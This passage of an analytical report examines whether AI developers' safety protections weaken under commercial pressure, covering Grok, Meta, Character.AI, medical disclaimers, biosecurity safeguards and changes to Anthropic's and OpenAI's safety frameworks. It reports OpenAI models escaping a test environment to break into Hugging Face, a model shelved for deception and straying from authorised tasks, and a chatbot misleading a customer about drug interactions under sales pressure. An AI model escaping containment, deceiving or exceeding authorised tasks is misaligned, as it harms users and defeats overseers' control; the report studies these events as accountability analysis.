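Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, which put more immediate pressure on xAI than an investigation could. But Grok also rose into the top ten free apps on Apple's App Store during the scandal, and that ranking helped advertise it.

The British regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12, as it confirmed in reply to a records request. By law, Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response before making a final decision. In October, it was still deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content. By then, X had changed its systems to block pornography consistently for minors and users who had not verified their age, after Ofcom found that some unverified users could see it.

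The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools was taking effect. European law already required X to report each year on the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only had to enforce its existing law.

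X's changes support the prediction that outside penalties make protections last, especially because xAI tied its restrictions to local law. But investigators took most of a year even though many of the images were plainly illegal, and xAI kept its new users in the meantime.

### Children at Meta and Character.AI

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though not descriptions of a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but had removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. People Reuters interviewed said Mark Zuckerberg had earlier complained that safety restrictions were making the chatbots boring.

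The extracts don't show whether Meta had loosened a stricter rule or had never written one. Within weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. No regulator had fined it over the rules, although senators and state attorneys general had demanded answers. Meta responded to publicity much faster than it had over scam adverts, perhaps because nobody could defend the rule in public and changing it cost little revenue.

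Character.AI gave up more when it restricted long conversations with invented characters, which were the core of its product. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for anyone under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. Its chief executive said minors were less than 10% of its users. Several families had sued the company over harm to their children, including deaths, and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it and six other companies.

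A company under growth pressure withdrew its main feature from a whole group of users, which the theory of drift does not predict. But the lawsuits had raised the cost of keeping those users, so the decision fits the threshold formula and supports the prediction about outside pressure. How well the withdrawal protects children depends on the same kind of age check that gave OpenAI trouble.

### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

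The best measurement across several companies is of a small safeguard, a chatbot's warning that it is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 models released between 2022 and 2025. They also gave 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin to 15 models that can read images. They ran every test three times in early 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly described the model's limits, so advice to see a doctor was not enough.

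| Models released in | Number tested | Answers to questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline is probably real, but less smooth than it looks in the table. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 average appears to come from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers.

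Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. By that average, the rate fell by about half, and most of the remaining disclaimers came from Google.

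Comparing versions of the same model avoids these problems. When asked about mammograms, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o added a disclaimer 11.7% of the time, the August version did so 1.7% of the time, and the November version never did. This safeguard eroded within six months. However, the researchers sent their questions directly to the models, and consumer apps may display their own warnings.

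Losing the disclaimers may not have done much harm. Models that read the images more accurately tended to add fewer disclaimers (a correlation of –0.64), so some of the warnings may have become less necessary. The earlier disclaimers were also badly placed. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 80.7% of answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of answers about drug safety and interactions, where a confident mistake can be dangerous.

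The study also does not show why the warnings disappeared. Training on users' ratings is a plausible cause, because people who dislike repetitive warnings may rate those answers lower, but developers may also have removed the warnings on purpose. The warnings protected users rather than outsiders, so their disappearance counts against the prediction that protections for outsiders disappear first. Users who read a fluent answer do not notice that a warning is missing.

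### Advertising and models told to sell

Early in 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for Americans on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised that adverts would not influence answers, and that it would not show them to minors or next to conversations on sensitive subjects such as health. Each extra conversation can now bring in advertising money directly, which gives product teams a new reason to increase use. Whether those promises last is a good test of the prediction that unenforced protections weaken sooner than enforced ones.

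A chatbot can also come under commercial pressure from a business that uses it to serve customers. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested eight models as sales assistants in 32 situations, such as selling supplements to someone on medication. Each model received five sets of instructions, ranging from neutral to "Revenue is the only metric". Another model played the customer, and a third scored how far the assistant had put sales ahead of safety.

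Six of the models failed badly in 17% to 41% of scenarios. xAI's Grok 4.1 had the highest rate, and in one conversation it told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed badly in 2% of scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in none. These rates probably cover all five levels of instructions. A caption in the paper attributes them to the most extreme level alone, but 2% of 32 scenarios is less than one scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, although human reviewers largely agreed with its scores. None of the models became more careful as the possible harm grew more serious.

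These results show how models behave, but not how companies instruct them. The researchers wrote the sales instructions and had no evidence that any developer or shop uses such extreme ones. Some failures occurred under neutral instructions, so sales pressure did not cause all of them. But the gap between 0% and 41% is large, and a shop that gives its assistant a sales target relies on a protection that someone else built and may change in the next version.

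## Protections against dangerous misuse and promises about releasing models

Most misuse of chatbots and image generators harms a few people at a time, but help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack could harm thousands, nearly all of them strangers to the company that built the model. Since 2025, leading developers have mostly strengthened their protections against this kind of misuse, even though the platform cases predict weak protections because the developer would bear so little of the harm. However, developers have weakened their promises about when they would hold a model back.

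### Stronger protections against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), mainly to stop people with modest skills and resources from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers, controls on who may use the model without them, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security measures against theft of the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

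According to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, bypassing one leading model's biology protections took about 40 times as much expert effort as bypassing those of another model released six months earlier. The institute still bypassed the protections of every system it tested.

Low cost probably helped. Anthropic (2026) says it could introduce ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It also says its policy of requiring the safeguards before launching new models pushed staff to build accurate classifiers. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because a product team that can't launch without a check has a reason to help improve it.

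This counts against the prediction that protections for outsiders weaken first, at least when the feared harm is catastrophic. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades for safety to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, even though their customers can build in the controls they need. However, customers who want to do harm can leave those controls out.

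OpenAI's treatment of political manipulation fits the prediction better. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the list of dangers that could stop a release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) highlighted this change. To be on the new list, a danger must be able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and its effects must be immediate or irreversible, so gradual disinformation doesn't qualify, even in large amounts. OpenAI still forbids political campaigning with its tools and investigates influence operations, but a model's release no longer depends on these rules.

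### What developers have relaxed

When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology block in August 2026, it replaced the crude classifier with a more precise one, so the change may have reduced safety only slightly. Anthropic has also promised to keep its classifiers "at least as robust" as its first version, which let through 4.4% of jailbreak attempts in tests.

That is a low minimum. If the current classifiers let through 0.5% (an invented figure), Anthropic could let through almost nine times as many and still keep the promise. In the same passage of the policy, Anthropic also says it will maintain "equally or more robust measures over time", which could mean that today's level is the minimum, but it's unclear from the policy which reading is right.

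Anthropic has also narrowed the standard. In May 2025, the month it introduced ASL-3, it decided that the security part need not protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal them. Until then it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic explained that it was concerned about large numbers of people getting around the protections, which a jailbreak makes more likely than a theft does. That reasoning may be sound, but an outsider can't tell whether a company narrowed a standard because the standard was badly drawn or because the company couldn't comply.

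An earlier change raises the same difficulty. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of safety tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Anthropic keeps a public record of the missed deadline and of each new version of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders never had that much information about TD Bank's monitoring rules.

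### Access for vetted customers

Vaccine researchers and security engineers need some of the answers that classifiers block, so Anthropic and OpenAI relax the protections for customers they have vetted. When Anthropic planned its scheme in 2024, it said it would judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats "trust-based access" as one way to show that a dangerous model is safe to offer, provided the people who get it are unlikely to cause severe harm.

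On paper, these schemes are much closer to an identity check than to Meta's exemptions. Meta was lenient with advertisers who spent a lot or bought through its partner agencies, and it stayed lenient after finding violations. The AI developers say they judge customers by who they are and what they intend to do. Refusing everyone would also leave honest engineers without help fixing flaws that attackers may find anyway.

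However, the vetting has to be very good, because the exemption lets users do so much more. In OpenAI's tests, verified users' access made Astra about 38 times as likely to complete a task that involved exploiting a software flaw. Suppose one ordinary user in 1,000 wants to attack somebody. For the average verified user to be no more dangerous than the average ordinary one, the vetting would have to cut that share to about one in 38,000. This estimate assumes the test tasks are a fair sample of what attackers want. It ignores the good that verified defenders do, and also stolen accounts, which would make the vetting less effective.

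Growth targets could corrupt trusted-access schemes if sales staff decided who counts as trustworthy, or if a large customer kept its access after misusing it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in defining "defender" broadly, since every defender is also a potential customer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for giving defenders advanced AI quickly, during what may be a brief period before attackers catch up. That can be good policy even if it also brings in customers. Approval rates by customer size and the number of verified users caught misusing their access would help outsiders judge whether exceptions depend on need.

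According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026 and now seek defence partnerships. This fits the prediction about exceptions, because a defence ministry is a valuable customer. But this case is harder to judge, because governments can also have legitimate reasons to use AI for defence, and a company may change its mind about military use for reasons other than money.

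### OpenAI's clause about rivals

If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements for that kind of danger. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

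OpenAI's reason is that its own caution can do less good when a rival is careless. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of harmful requests in some area, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. Attackers who know this will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter blocking annoys honest users and stops few attacks.

But not every attacker will switch. If 100 people with bad intentions keep using OpenAI's model and OpenAI lowers its blocking rate to 60%, the model will let through 40 of their requests instead of five. The clause lets OpenAI decide whether such a rise is meaningful.

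The conditions prevent the worst version of the race between the two payment apps. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But both could weaken their protections until they were only slightly stricter than those of the least careful developer in the market.

### Anthropic's pause promise

The safety levels in Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer quotes this wording in its report on the February 2026 version, which dropped the commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter on its own.

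Anthropic gives several reasons. If careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Tests had also proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. The political climate in the United States had moved against regulation. And the strictest security level Anthropic might need was "currently not possible", according to a study it cites by the research organisation RAND.

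Whether the argument about competitors is right depends on how much a pause would strengthen them. Suppose a careful developer adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds four. If the careful developer pauses and its customers and researchers move to the rival, the rival might then add six points, and the pause would increase the total from five to six. If the rival then added only 4.5 points, the pause would reduce the total. It is hard to estimate how much a pause would strengthen rivals, and a company that wants to keep selling has an interest in overestimating it.

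The new policy requires Anthropic to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The policy contains no such promise for when a close competitor is careless, although commercial pressure would be greatest then. Participants in the laboratory race were also more likely to take risks after their rivals had. Anthropic remains free to pause in that situation and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

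This supports the prediction that promises become conditional on what rivals do. But the wording alone can't show whether growth pressure caused the change. A company that cared only about reducing total risk might write the same policy, and Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

### The critics and what Anthropic kept

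In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, was not at the company when it made those commitments. Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers public goals that the company aspires to meet. The critics' underlying point is that a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive. Anthropic dropped that promise while acknowledging in its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

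When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped pause commitments. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

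People with such different views probably signed for different reasons, so the number of names is weak evidence of which criticism is right. The charge that Anthropic went back on a promise is fair, but the February rewrite did not make Anthropic's models any easier to misuse. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any existing protections.

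Anthropic also took on new duties to publish regular reports on its models' risks and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review them. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of one report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to be more dangerous. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An outside group that can see withheld material and publish such a verdict is a real check, though it cannot stop a release.

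### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's own rules require it to halt development of any model that reaches its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached the Critical level. The company said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

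OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed. OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its automatic monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, compared with the 1% that Anthropic reports for its newest classifiers. After a few years without an incident, managers will be tempted to cut back monitoring that uses this much computing.

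OpenAI slowed down rather than halting, and continued some work on Astra under the new controls. But in August it had not confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, only that it could not rule this out. It confirmed this on September 1 and set out the required safeguards. It is arguable whether OpenAI followed the rule exactly, but it did give up time and computing power that it could have used to stay ahead of its rivals.

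### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks.

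The delay is a notable change from 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. It counts against the theory of drift, which predicts that a company under competitive pressure will find a reason to release a finished model. It is weaker evidence about misuse protections, since a model that deceives people also harms OpenAI's own customers. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

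Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, but the company's leaders appoint its members and make the final decision, which the board can reverse. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The group is therefore in a similar position to Wells Fargo's chief risk officer, who could warn the branch division but could not give it orders. Anthropic has made a designated officer responsible for approving relevant releases, which is closer to a veto.

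### Moonshot's weaker hacker

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

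Anyone can download the model, so Moonshot had to make this choice before release. The choice is evidence that a company in a close race will sometimes accept a worse score to limit misuse. But a model that scores 81% may still help an attacker a lot, and the lower score does not seem to have hurt Moonshot's position. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in December the model led downloadable models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

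### State laws and small fines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks and must report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

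SB 53 gives voluntary promises some legal force, because California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expects to struggle to keep a promise therefore has a reason to remove it first.

Developers can also split their promises between documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses the legal requirements, while the older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic likewise keeps a compliance framework separate from its scaling policy. As a result, the law may not cover the more demanding promises, though a court would have to decide that.

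The fines are small compared with the revenue at stake. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers and 0.005% for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. Taiwan's fines for unverified scam adverts were smaller but applied to every advert, so they could add up to more than Meta's profit there. A developer publishes only a few frameworks and reports, so there are far fewer possible violations to fine.

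Ordinary lawsuits may cost companies more. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable. Incident reports and audits could give later plaintiffs better evidence. An auditor who can inspect a company's records is also harder to mislead than Japan's regulators were when they searched Meta's public database.

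It is too early to say whether legally backed protections last longer than voluntary ones. But the first year fits the narrower forecast that developers would keep publishing frameworks while changing what they promise. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect and published an explanation.

### A rule for every developer

A rule that bound all developers would remove the excuse that rivals are less careful. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Anthropic has called for outside bodies to decide which developers must prove that their models are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

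Developers might also agree with one another to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold, but competition law could treat a joint delay as an illegal restriction of output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even the possibility of an investigation may deter companies from cooperating, and proposes that the United States give them legal protection for genuine safety work. Such protection would need limits, since companies could use a safety agreement to keep out new competitors.

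A developer that calls for shared rules gives up little until somebody enforces them, just as Hong Kong's voluntary anti-scam charter required little of Meta. Supporting a specific law that would delay its own next model would be a better sign that the developer is sincere.
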